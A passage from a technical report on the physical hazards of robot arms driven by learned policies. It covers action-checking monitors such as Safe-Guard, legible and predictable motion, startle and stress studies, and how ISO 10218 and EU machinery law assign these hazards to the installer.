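| Exact collision check | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |

The collision check was slightly better at preventing contact but barely reduced drops, because the shapes and positions of objects don't show whether a grip will hold. Safe-Guard more than halved the drops, and much of that improvement came from the predicted images. Without them, 43 trials involved a drop or lost support.

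#### Three scenarios on a real arm

The researchers then staged three hazards with a UR7e arm, using 20 layouts for each. In the first, a bottle stood in the arm's path, and in the second, a cup stood near the edge of the table. In the third, they lowered the target by 3 cm so that the arm would press into the table. They counted a hazard as having occurred if the bottle toppled, the cup fell or the contact force between gripper and table exceeded 15 N. Two observers who did not know which monitor was running judged the results from video and force readings.

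The depth-based check traced the gripper's planned path through a camera's depth measurements and rejected paths that came too close to anything. Twenty more layouts per scenario contained no hazard and were used to count false alarms. Shan and colleagues report completed tasks only for the runs with no monitor and those with Safe-Guard.

| | Bottle in path | Cup near edge | Lowered approach | Total |
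|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards, no monitor | 14 | 15 | 14 | 43 of 60 |
| Hazards, depth check | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 of 60 |
| Hazards, Safe-Guard | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 60 |
| False alarms, depth check | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 of 60 |
| False alarms, Safe-Guard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 60 |
| Completed, no monitor | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 of 60 |
| Completed, Safe-Guard | 15 | 14 | 15 | 44 of 60 |

The depth check prevented 24 of the 43 hazards, while Safe-Guard prevented 37 with a third as many false alarms. Safe-Guard also more than doubled the number of completed tasks, but added 2.6 s per hazardous layout. In ordinary tasks on the same arm, where there were fewer hazards to prevent, the success rate was 74.0% with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without it.

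With only 60 runs, the six hazards observed are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 20%. The monitor also needed 258 human-checked examples from this particular arm. 25 hazards remained when it was trained only in simulation, and 23 when it was trained only on the real examples. None of the three scenarios involved a knife, a hot load or a person within reach.

#### False alarms and late consequences

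In the 400 simulated trials, Safe-Guard rejected 146 of 178 hazardous sets of commands, or 82%. It also rejected about 5% of the safe sets (520), so more than three-quarters of its rejections were unnecessary.

The proportion would be worse for a policy that rarely did anything dangerous. If one set of commands in 10,000 were hazardous and the two rates stayed the same, the arm would back away needlessly about 650 times for each hazard it prevented. At 1.4 s per retreat, it would lose about 15 minutes per hazard prevented. This may be acceptable on a packing line, but a person waiting for a cup of tea might switch the monitor off. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more hazards through.

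Twelve of the 39 remaining hazardous trials began with commands that looked safe within the one-second window that Safe-Guard covers but led to an accident later. A knife left over the edge of a worktop, or bleach poured into a kettle, would cause harm long after that window. A monitor could reject the command to release the knife or pour the bleach if its training labels counted the resulting state as dangerous, but waiting for a visible accident would be too late.

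### When the checker is also learned

The main objection to these checks is that they try to correct one neural network with another. In Agarwal's filter, the barrier calculation is ordinary mathematics, but a model chooses the object to avoid, so the calculation does not help if the model passes it the wrong object or none at all. In 6 of 624 episodes, the model used a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected something else.

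A learned predictive filter has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The filter compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can end up with the same numbers. The filter must then treat them alike. A better network cannot fix this if the camera never recorded the difference, as with the overheating pan in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

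The checker may also fail in the same situations as the policy. WAtcher uses one video network both to choose movements and to predict their results, so both stages may miss a hazard that the network cannot predict, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the policy and the checker fail independently, which would make the combination look safer than it is. On real images, the network's predictions also blur beyond about 0.3 s, although Safe-Guard uses a frame more than a second ahead.

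None of these checks has a certified failure rate. Engineers calculate the rate for a conventional safety function from the failure rates of its components and the faults its design can detect, but no such data exist for how often a neural network overlooks a glass in poor light. Establishing a rate by testing alone would be slow. A check would have to catch about 300 independent hazards in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. Showing that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for performance level d, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

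#### Adding a check without removing a limit

Object-aware checks can be useful without meeting the same standard as the certified limits, as long as they add to those limits and do not replace them. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for separate layers of monitoring and intervention that cover physical constraints, whether an action makes sense in context, and people's intentions and expectations. With this design, the object-aware check passes its corrected command to the robot controller, which then applies the certified limits. If the check is wrong, the arm still cannot exceed its speed limit or leave its zone.

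There is a good case for fitting a check that prevents 37 of 43 hazards, but the check could still cause harm. An arm that backs away from a bottle may move towards someone's hand, and a speed limit does not control its direction. A sudden retreat can also shake a cup or loosen a poor grip. The more likely problem is that an installer who trusts the check raises the speed limit or takes down a fence. The check would then have to replace the lost protection, and its failure rate would matter as much as that of any other safety function.

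#### What assurance would need to cover

Before anyone relies on an object-aware check, its supplier would have to state what it can detect and under what conditions. A light curtain comes with a figure for the smallest object it reliably detects. The specification for a kitchen robot's check might list the types of load, the surroundings, the range of lighting and how much of an object may be hidden, with a measured rate of missed hazards for each combination. The test cases should include movements that the robot's own policy proposes, since errors invented for the test may be easier to recognise.

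The system also needs a safe response when recognition fails. Passing on the original command, as Agarwal's software does when its equations have no solution, is the wrong default for a safety function. If the camera cannot identify a load, the robot could treat it as a full cup with a sharp edge and follow the strictest rules for both. The robot would relax those rules when it recognised a dry sponge, and an unfamiliar object would delay the work instead of causing an accident. Mistaking a full cup for a sponge would still be dangerous, so the supplier would have to measure that error separately.

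Conventional engineering can handle the other parts of the chain. A certified timer could bring the arm to a controlled stop if the check missed its deadline, as long as stopping was safe with that load. An independent sensor, such as a thermometer in the fixture or a slip sensor in the fingers, would make the policy and the check less likely to fail together. The supplier would need to repeat the tests after every update to the policy, the recognition model or the questions it answers, because a new model can miss hazards that the old one caught.

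## Permitted motion that people do not expect

A robot can handle the right object on a collision-free path and still startle someone. Neither motion limits nor object-aware checks account for what people nearby expect the arm to do next. When the arm moves differently, a person may snatch a hand away, step back or drop what they are holding, and get hurt.

### Predictability and legibility

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability from legibility. Predictability is how well a motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legibility is how quickly and clearly a motion reveals its goal to an observer who does not know it. A worker who has just asked the robot for the right-hand cup mainly needs predictability, while a colleague across the bench who did not hear the request needs legibility.

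Both definitions assume that people expect a robot to act efficiently, which means keeping some cost C low. The cost could be the length of the path, for example. For a known goal, the score of a complete path is

predictability = exp(−C)

so the cheapest path is the most predictable. An observer who does not know the goal has to compare the candidates. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, restate the rule from Dragan's work, which in simplified notation is

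P(g | motion so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(C(start to g) − C(here to g))

P(g) is how likely the observer thought goal g was before the arm moved. The exponent is how much the arm's motion so far has reduced the cost of reaching g, so a motion that has brought the arm much closer to one cup than to the other makes that cup more likely. Legibility is the weighted average of this probability for the true goal over the whole movement. The weight at time t is T − t, where T is the length of the movement in seconds, so early clues count for more than late ones.

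In this example, two cups stand 60 cm in front of the gripper, one 10 cm to the left of its starting line and one 10 cm to the right. The robot is going to the right-hand cup. C is 0.3 times the path length in centimetres, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets. The table compares a straight path with two that swing out to the right, reach their widest point 30 cm forward and then turn in towards the cup.

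| Path to the right-hand cup | Length | Observer's probability for that cup, 15 cm forward | 30 cm forward | Predictability relative to the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 61 cm | 58% | 72% | 1 |
| Out to 20 cm right | 68 cm | 78% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Out to 40 cm right | 92 cm | 92% | 99% | 0.00008 |

With the 20 cm swing, the colleague can be nearly certain of the goal at the halfway point. But the worker who asked for the cup expected a straight reach, and in the model, the swing is only about an eighth as likely as that reach. The two properties conflict because the swing that helps the colleague identify the goal looks like an unexplained detour to the worker.

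The 40 cm swing is the most legible of the three by the formula, but the formula does not predict how real observers respond to a swing that large. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested such paths on novices and found that exaggeration helped only up to a point, beyond which it confused people and made them less confident about the robot's intent. Their planner therefore limits how far a path may depart from the expected one.

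Wallkotter and colleagues found that the viewing angle also affected how legible a motion was to people. In the cup example, someone standing to the robot's right sees the helpful swing as an arm coming towards them.

### Surprise at low speed

When the cost function is path length, neither formula includes speed, so an arm that takes the straight path at 0.1 m/s scores the same as one that takes it at 1 m/s. Slowing an unexpected movement gives people more time to respond, but they still don't expect it. An arm that someone thought was switched off can startle them just by starting to move.

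*Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) used video recordings of 29 participants to measure how often they showed signs of startle or surprise as a robot arm approached. At the closest approach, they showed such signs in 25–50% of cases, even though the arm was moving at only 0.03 m/s, about an eighth of the reduced speed of manual mode. The signs included facial expressions, so the share of people who made a sudden movement was probably lower.

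### Why learned policies are harder to anticipate

Workers learn where a robot's arm will go by watching it repeat a conventional program, but a learned policy may take a different path each time, even when nobody has moved anything.

Random sampling is one reason a robot's motion can surprise people. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes policies that begin with random numbers and refine them into a sequence of movements. If some training demonstrations passed a glass on the left and others on the right, the arm may pass it on the left in one cycle and on the right in the next.

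People may also wrongly expect the robot's policy to respond continuously. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a vision-language-action model needs 50 to 300 ms to process one observation, while the joints need a new target at least 50 times a second. Many policies therefore output a "chunk" of movements that lasts 0.5 to 2 s. While the arm executes its part of the chunk, the policy does not react to anything new. Someone who reaches across the bench and expects the arm to give way, as a colleague would, may see it carry on for a second or more. A certified protective stop still works during that time, if the installation has one that detects people.

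The robot can also move unexpectedly when it switches between chunks, because the new chunk may follow a different plan. Suppose the old plan passes a glass on the left, the new one passes it on the right, and their gripper positions are 5 cm apart at the switch. With a new target every 20 ms, closing that gap in one step would require 2.5 m/s, and a 1 m/s speed limit would stop the arm. If the software spreads the change over 0.25 s, the gripper darts sideways at an average of 0.2 m/s, which even a 0.25 m/s limit allows.

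Some robots also stop between chunks while the policy computes the next one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) says these pauses are visible and that many earlier systems had them by default. A person may take such a pause for the end of the task and reach in just as the arm starts again. Retries are just as ambiguous, since the arm may back off, hover and reach in again after a missed grasp. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that hesitation can mean caution, yielding, replanning or failure, and that abrupt replanning and jitter can violate people's expectations even when the goal is obvious.

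Engineers can smooth the motion in several ways, some of which make the arm less responsive. *When to Switch* (2026) reports that chunks four times as long cut a real robot's idle time to about a fifth. But with longer chunks, the policy also goes longer without using new information. Averaging the old and new chunks reduces the jolt but can produce poor movements. If one chunk passes a glass on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average goes through the glass. A more promising method keeps the movements the arm will make while the policy is computing unchanged, then generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them.

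These papers are about idle time, acceleration and task success. No published experiment seems to compare how often a learned policy and a fixed program startle the same people, so the claim that learned policies cause more surprise is inferred from how they work. The closest evidence comes from experiments with deliberately irregular paths, described below.

### From surprise to injury

Speed and separation monitoring assumes that nobody approaches the robot faster than its formula allows, and that the danger is contact with the robot. Surprised people can react in several ways that do not fit these assumptions.

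| Reaction | Possible injury | What distance monitoring does |
|---|---|---|
| A hand jerks into the arm or its tool | Bruise, fracture or cut | May stop the arm, but the hand can move faster than the formula assumes |
| A hand jerks onto a blade or hot part on the bench | Cut or burn | Nothing, because the hazard is not the robot |
| The person steps back | A fall, or a collision with a forklift truck | Registers a larger separation and may let the robot speed up |
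| The person drops a load | Broken foot or scald | Nothing |
| Stress draws attention away from other work | Accident at another machine | Nothing |
| The person no longer trusts the robot | Depends on what they do to avoid or disable it | Works only while the sensor stays on |
| The person stops paying attention to the robot | Collision with the arm | Covers it, up to the assumed walking speed |

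A startled hand moving at 3 m/s would cover 0.6 m in 0.2 s, but the separation-distance formula assumes at most 2.0 m/s and so allows for only 0.4 m. A separation of more than a metre would usually keep the robot arm out of reach, so the faster hand matters most where a robot and a person share a workpiece and safety depends on power and force limiting.

When a person flinches into a robot, the speed of the hand can matter far more than the speed of the robot. If an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moves at 0.25 m/s into a 0.6 kg hand that is at rest, the collision involves about 0.02 J. If the hand is moving towards the arm at 3 m/s, the collision involves 3.0 J, six times the 0.49 J limit for a hand. Stopping the arm beforehand reduces this only to 2.5 J. Driving the robot into a stationary force gauge does not test this case, because the gauge does not move towards the robot. A padded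 arm would still help, and so would keeping corners and tools away from the side where people put their hands.

Stepping back is the clearest case of a reaction for which distance monitoring gives the wrong result. The scanner measures how far the person is from the robot, so a person who backs away from it into the path of a truck registers as safer.

None of the experiments below recorded an injury, and none followed workers for long enough to link surprise to accidents. Accident statistics do not establish that link either. The Korean study described earlier sorted accidents by what struck or trapped the worker, so it would probably have recorded a worker flinching into a robot arm as an ordinary collision. To estimate the risk, an assessor needs to know how often people startle, how often a startle turns into a large movement, and how often that movement brings the person into contact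 with something dangerous. The experiments give rough figures for only the first.

### How people move around a robot

The best recent measurements of movement come from *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026). In the study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, putting stickers on a board at each end. On each crossing, a wheeled robot came the other way at no more than 0.33 m/s. The robot used five navigation methods with each person, in varied order.

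The first method only avoided collisions. The second also favoured movements that made the robot's destination obvious. The other three indicated which side the robot would pass on. One picked a side at random and kept to it, another adapted the side to the walker's movements, and the third, Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the robot and the walker seemed to be settling on.

The researchers used motion tracking to find when each encounter was resolved, meaning the moment from which the predicted gap between walker and robot stayed above 0.8 m. The table gives this in seconds before the two passed each other, so larger numbers mean earlier resolution. The last two columns come from questionnaires with nine-point scales.

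| Method | Resolved before passing | Robot's share of the avoidance | Rated competence | Rated discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Shows destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |
| Shows a fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Shows an adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |

The participants walked at about 1.1 m/s, so the gap between them and the robot closed at roughly 1.4 m/s. With Social Momentum, the person and the robot typically resolved the encounter while still more than 2 m apart. When the robot showed only its destination, they resolved it almost as they passed. People also changed speed less abruptly with the three methods that showed a passing side than with the other two.

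The destination method did badly because it was designed to show where the robot was going, and anyone in a corridor can already see that a robot coming towards them is heading for the far end. In this setting, the most predictable path is also the most legible path to the destination, but it does not show on which side the robot will pass. The usefulness of a definition of legibility therefore depends on which goals it includes.

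The questionnaire answers did not always match the measured movements. People walked more smoothly with the fixed-side method than with plain collision avoidance, but they did not rate it as more competent. Their answers about whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between methods.

The gap was wider among a second group of 45 people, who walked the same corridor while distracted by listening to a recorded passage and answering questions on a phone. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three methods tested, so a survey alone would not have shown that encounters were resolved earlier with Social Momentum (2.35 s) and the adaptive side (1.78 s) than with plain collision avoidance (0.81 s).

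The resolution time is an imperfect measure of understanding. The analysis was exploratory and chosen after the main results, and a robot that swerves early widens the predicted gap even if the walker notices nothing. However, the walkers did most of the avoiding under every method. They were mostly young people from a university, they met one slow robot at a time, and none carried anything dangerous to spill, such as a pan of oil. The study supports the claim that a robot's path changes how smoothly people move, but it provides no direct evidence about startle.

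### Stress, effort and comfort

Stress can lead to injury by taking attention away from the work, and the evidence for that is thinner. (Employers' legal duties on psychological stress are a separate matter.)

*Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to testing the irregular motion that a learned policy can produce. Its 28 participants worked beside an industrial robot in virtual reality, inspecting parts that the robot held up while they did a separate production task. The robot repeated a regular pattern for half of them, and often changed direction and strayed from its path for the rest. Every participant worked with the robot at both 0.75 and 1.4 m/s.

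| | Regular path | Irregular path | 0.75 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct inspection answer | 4.3 s | 4.9 s | – | – |
| Rated effort | – | – | 40.7 | 44.7 |

The irregular path slowed people down, and the higher speed felt like more effort. The slowdown fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.055), and some of the extra 0.6 s may be the time needed to follow a part along a wandering path. The production task, which is the better test of whether an erratic robot distracts people from other work, showed no significant difference. A later journal paper on the same question, *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration*, similarly reports that less predictability lowered performance and faster movement raised ratings of task load and anxiety. People in virtual reality also know that the robot cannot hurt them.

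Physiological measurements don't rely on people reporting how they feel, but they are hard to interpret. In *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, Kato and Arai found that people showed more bodily signs of emotional stress when an industrial robot approached faster or was closer to them.

Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, put heart and skin-conductance sensors on 17 people seated in an apartment while one or two four-legged robots walked around them. The readings suggested more stress when robots were present than during a relaxing nature video used as the baseline, more with two robots than with one, and more when the robots were travelling through the rooms than when they were searching them. Sitting together rather than alone made no significant difference. The readings returned towards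 the baseline once the robots had gone. But the video was a very calm baseline, and skin conductance rises with interest as well as fear.

In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) recruited 40 students with no experience of physical robots. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts at a table while a robot arm opposite took blocks away, and rated their comfort after each of 12 rounds. The researchers varied the arm's speed, how far its workspace overlapped with the student's, and whether it took a straight path or first lined up with the target column of blocks to make its target clearer.

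Only the overlap had a significant effect. People were less comfortable when the arm worked in the same area as their hands. Speed (p = 0.99) and legibility (p = 0.57) made no detectable difference. This is still consistent with the finding that speed causes stress, because the "fast" arm averaged only 0.19 m/s, a quarter of the slower speed in the virtual-reality experiment, and each group had only 20 people. The results do suggest that once an arm is slow, installers can improve people's comfort more by moving its work away from their hands than by slowing it further.

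### Tying speed to expectation

*Expectable Motion Unit* uses data from its experiment with 29 people to estimate how often a robot arm causes startle or surprise at each combination of speed and distance. An engineer chooses an acceptable frequency, and the software slows the arm whenever its speed at the current distance would startle or surprise people more often than that. In a validation experiment with 11 people, the method avoided involuntary motion in five out of six cases.

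The method suits learned policies because it acts on speed and distance, whatever movement the policy proposes. It is also limited by its data. If an arm moving at 0.03 m/s still startles or surprises people in at least a quarter of close approaches, slowing it cannot reduce the frequency to 5% at that distance, so the arm would have to stay farther away. And because the model uses only speed and distance, it gives the same result whether the arm is following its usual path or has just switched to a different one.

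*Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018) reports that people preferred a large robot that slowed gradually as it approached to one that came in faster and braked abruptly. Protective stops are abrupt by design, so a robot that often runs into its limits may startle people, even though the stops are meant to protect them. Software that slows the arm well before the limit would make this less likely.

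### Legible paths and signals

Legible paths have helped in some experiments with robot arms. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved task performance, made a physical collaboration more fluent, and raised people's ratings of trust or comfort. Howell and colleagues found no effect on comfort, perhaps because their participants had little need to know which block the arm would take. Legibility probably helps most when people have to act on their prediction of what the robot will do, as the walkers in the hallway did.

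Researchers have begun to build legibility into learned policies. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a policy whose paths can be adjusted from deliberately ambiguous to highly legible. At the most legible setting, it matched an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, on two computed legibility scores and completed every task. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for needing manual tuning. If there is only one cup on the table, for example, the arm's goal is already clear, and a detour would only make the arm less predictable.

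Computed scores depend on the formula's assumptions, including the one that fails for very exaggerated paths. They also measure only the shape of a path, so a robot with a high score can still start suddenly or jolt between chunks.

A lamp, a tone or a projected arrow can announce a robot's movement before it starts, which the path of the movement cannot do. Koppenborg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people reacted more positively when a signal announced the robot's movements. But people must also pay attention to each extra signal. In a loosely comparable study, Kato and Arai found that adding voice guidance and an optical pointer to written assembly instructions increased mental stress, though those aids explained the worker's task rather than the robot's next move.

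If a robot with a learned policy signals its next movement, the signal also has to be accurate. The software has planned the arm's motion only for the rest of the current chunk of actions, perhaps a second, and the next chunk may follow a different plan. One way to detect this is to generate several chunks from the same images and compare them. *Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) treats a wide spread among the samples as a sign that several futures are still plausible, and uses it to adjust the arm's stiffness. A robot could use the same measure to delay an announcement or hold the arm back until the samples agree. According to the paper, the spread is not a calibrated probability and does not show whether the scene is unlike anything in the training data, which is when odd movements are most likely.

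### Do people simply get used to it?

There is good evidence that surprise fades, perhaps within a shift. In *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2023) analysed data from the 29 people in the startle experiment and 15 more who met the robot with its speed controller on. They found strong habituation and no significant influence of sociodemographic factors. In Howell's experiment, discomfort was low under every condition after 12 rounds.

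Formal training may add little to exposure alone. *The influence of an interactive user training on perceived safety in HRI* compared 16 people who had 30 minutes of hands-on training with 14 who had none. Training had no significant effect on how safe people felt, but habituation did. With groups that small, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and people who feel safer do not necessarily flinch less.

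Habituation does not fully solve the problem, partly because visitors, new staff and a home robot's first users have had no time to get used to the robot. Nertinger and colleagues conclude that a robot should move very defensively when it first meets lay users. A robot could do this with an ordinary speed setting that somebody raises after the first few sessions.

People also get used to a pattern of motion, and a learned policy may not keep to one. Someone who has seen the arm pass the glass on the left two hundred times expects it to go left. On the rare cycle when it goes right, they could be more surprised than they would have been on the first day, when they were watching closely. Pagliarani and colleagues make a related point about evaluation, that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. A software update can change the whole pattern overnight. The habituation experiments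 lasted minutes and do not test any of this.

If habituation cut startles from 25% of close approaches to 1%, a robot that made 200 close approaches a day would still startle somebody about twice a day. Most of those startles would cause no injury, as long as nothing dangerous was within reach.

An installer can make a startled reaction less dangerous without predicting what people expect the robot to do. They can move the knife rack and the hot pan out of reach of a flinching arm, pad the side of the robot that faces people, and keep truck routes and steps away from where someone would back off. These measures don't make the robot less surprising, but they work even when people haven't learned how it moves, such as on the first day, during a visit, or after an update.

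## Who must deal with the hazards the limits leave

Whoever installs the robot must deal with most of the hazards that speed and zone limits leave, for example by moving the knife rack or padding the robot. The people who write robot standards know about these gaps and don't regard an arm as a safe machine just because its limits are certified. The standards separate making an arm from making a working installation, and they treat dropped loads, sharp tools and heat mainly as problems of the installation.

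### The arm and the application

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the arm, its controller and the means of programming it, and Part 2 covers the application. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) defines a robot system as a robot plus an end-effector and supporting equipment, such as a vision system. An application is a robot system plus workpieces, a task program and any surrounding machinery.

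A learned policy does the same job as a task program, so the natural reading of ISO's definitions is that it belongs to the application, although they do not mention neural networks. The integrator, who designs and assembles the application, therefore has to assess what objects the policy might make the arm pick up as well as how fast the arm moves. This is true even if one company built the arm and another trained the policy.

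This is also why Part 2, like Part 1, avoids the term "collaborative robot". A light, padded arm may be fit to work beside people while it carries sponges, but not once someone gives it a screwdriver.

Several changes in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 concern loads and grippers. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, describes a new safety function for normal stops, such as those at the end of a shift. A normal stop should not release the load by accident. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition also includes ISO's previously separate guidance on end-effectors and manual loading stations.

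The integrator also has some discretion over the safety functions. IBF Solutions lists d as the default performance level for a protective stop and for the 250 mm/s reduced speed, and c for an emergency stop. A designer can choose a different level, but must then carry out and document a fuller risk assessment.

European law divides the work in a similar way. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, treats an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself, such as a bare arm, as "partly completed machinery". It also counts anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A factory that buys an arm, a gripper and a policy and connects them itself therefore takes on the manufacturer's duties for the resulting machine.

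### Where the European edition handles each hazard

EU machinery law sets "essential requirements" in general terms, and standards give manufacturers one voluntary way to meet them. In the European edition of Part 2, Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the 2006 Machinery Directive. The table below draws on that annex. The Directive has no requirement specifically about task errors or startle, so the rows for those hazards show the nearest requirement.

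| Hazard | Requirement in the Directive | What Part 2 offers, with clause numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or thrown load | Falling or ejected objects | General clause on end-effectors (5.9.1) |
| Sharp tool | Sharp edges and rough surfaces | Mechanical design (5.2.2.4), layout (5.4.4), end-effectors (5.9), collaborative applications (5.14.1) |
| Hot or cold load | Extreme temperature | Temperature and fire risks (5.2.6) |
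| Chemicals | Emissions of hazardous substances | Hazardous substances (5.2.4) |
| Laser tool | Laser radiation | Lasers and laser equipment (5.11) |
| Task error | Safe and reliable control systems | Position holding (5.2.8), integration (5.3), motion limiting (5.4.7), safety functions (5.5), stopping (5.6.1), controls (5.7), end-effectors (5.9) |
| Startle | Ergonomics | Layout (5.4.1, 5.4.3 and 5.4.4), protective equipment (5.8.6.1), manual stations (5.12.2.1), hand guiding (5.14.4.2) |

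Part 2 covers motion limits in clauses 5.4.7 (limiting motion) and 5.5.6 (monitoring speed). The annex lists neither clause in its rows for falling objects, edges, temperature, chemicals or lasers. It matches the Directive's general principles to all of clause 5, which includes both motion clauses, but the specific clauses it lists for these hazards concern the gripper, the layout and the process.

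ISO explains in the European edition that complying with a clause gives a "presumption of conformity" with the matching requirement. This means authorities assume that the machine meets the requirement unless there is evidence that it does not. The annex does not prove that following a clause makes a particular installation safe. The presumption applies only within the standard's scope and while the EU's Official Journal lists the standard.

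The integrator must also do the engineering, such as working out how hard a gripper must hold an oily casting during a protective stop. The requirement on falling objects is a single sentence requiring manufacturers to take precautions, and the annex matches it to one general clause on end-effectors.

As worded, the requirements also cover some loads poorly. The Machinery Regulation forbids sharp edges on accessible parts of a machine only as far as the machine's purpose allows, and a robot built to cut vegetables needs a blade. A knife that the robot picks up from a worktop is arguably not part of the machine. The temperature rule is broader and covers hot materials as well as machine parts, so it applies to the 300 °C bolt. The rule on hazardous substances covers those that a machine "produces", which probably excludes a bottle of bleach from the cupboard.

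The legal requirements for stopping go beyond what a simple motion monitor checks. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. For example, a robot pressing a hot part against someone's hand could need to move away, because braking in place would prolong the burn. The machine must also not drop or eject anything it is holding if the power fails.

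The legal benefit of following the new edition may be brief. The Official Journal listed both parts on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, but under the 2006 Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. Annex ZA refers only to the Directive, so the standards would normally need a new listing to give the same presumption of conformity for machines sold after that date.

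### Uses and loads outside the standard

Part 2 does not cover homes, places open to the public, healthcare, or the lifting or transporting of people. It therefore does not apply to the NEO home robot or to the robots that hand coffee to care-home residents in Rachman and colleagues' example.

Even in a factory, the ISO standard excludes some hazards. It doesn't cover acids, molten metal or any other load "the nature of which could lead to dangerous situations". It also excludes explosive surroundings, hazardous radiation, noise, hygiene requirements and the processing of materials such as food. A laboratory counts as an industrial environment, so if a robot there moves bottles of acid, the standard covers the arm and its guards but not the danger from the acid.

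The boundary is less clear for everyday loads. ISO's hot bolt example suggests they are within scope, while the exclusion names molten metal. A kitchen knife could fall on either side, because it is an everyday load whose nature can lead to dangerous situations.

An exclusion does not relieve anyone of responsibility. The manufacturer must still meet the law's requirements on hazardous substances, for instance, but cannot cite Part 2 as evidence that it has. For the laboratory robot, the manufacturer must find another standard that covers acids or make the safety case from scratch.

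The standard partly covers a humanoid in a factory. The definition of an industrial robot includes arms on a mobile platform, but the standard excludes hazards from the platform's movement. On that reading, Part 2 would cover the risk that a humanoid drops a casting on someone's foot, but not the risk that it falls on them.

### Tasks that nobody listed

Part 2 covers intended use and misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. In a conventional cell, the robot does only what its program specifies, so the integrator can usually list every task and load and choose protective measures to suit. The heaviest part determines how strong the fence must be, and the hottest part determines how long parts must cool.

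A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model can accept an instruction that its risk assessment does not cover and pick up an object that nobody expected to be there. Even if the assessment is correct for every task it covers, nobody has checked whether the robot's grip on this object is strong enough, whether the object is sharp or what happens if it spills.

Such tasks are arguably foreseeable. A company that advertises a robot that follows any spoken instruction should expect someone to ask for a knife, and could hardly deny responsibility by claiming surprise. But the manufacturer, which had no list of tasks to assess, would then have one too long to manage. A kitchen with 50 objects, 20 places to put them and 5 things to do with each gives 5,000 combinations. At ten minutes each, assessing them would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, without accounting for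 the order of the steps or what is nearby.

Current policies are also less versatile than the argument assumes. Fang and colleagues found that they often carry out a familiar task when given a new one. This limits how many unlisted tasks a robot can finish, but a robot can also injure someone by doing a listed task at the wrong moment, such as pouring from a kettle after the person has taken the cup away.

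An integrator does not have to assess each task separately. An assessment of "any load up to 5 kg, lifted no higher than 0.8 m" covers both a casting and a bag of flour. This works for drops, because the energy depends only on the load's weight and height. It works less well for spills and hardly at all for task errors, because the harm can depend on where the robot puts something. For example, a robot that puts bleach in a kettle instead of a locked cupboard could poison someone.

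#### Restricting objects and instructions

The most direct solution is to make the list of instructions short again. If it has only 20 approved instructions, someone can assess each one. But a policy may not follow its instructions, so the list does not set a firm limit on the robot's behaviour.

Restricting the objects is more reliable, as long as something physical enforces it. If a conveyor brings only four kinds of part into a closed cell, the robot may mistake one kind for another but cannot pick up a fifth kind. The integrator can assess all four, including what happens when the robot puts one where another belongs. The robot could still pick up a spanner that a maintenance worker left behind, so the assessment also has to cover tools and the checks that keep them out.

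The restriction removes part of the reason for using a learned policy, but the policy can still handle parts that arrive at odd angles, which is difficult to program by hand. The restriction is much harder to maintain in a home because every shopping trip brings in new objects.

#### Reassessing after each update

A new version of a policy may do things that the old one did not, so it is sensible to repeat the risk assessment. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) already calls for the original assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when the machine goes on sale.

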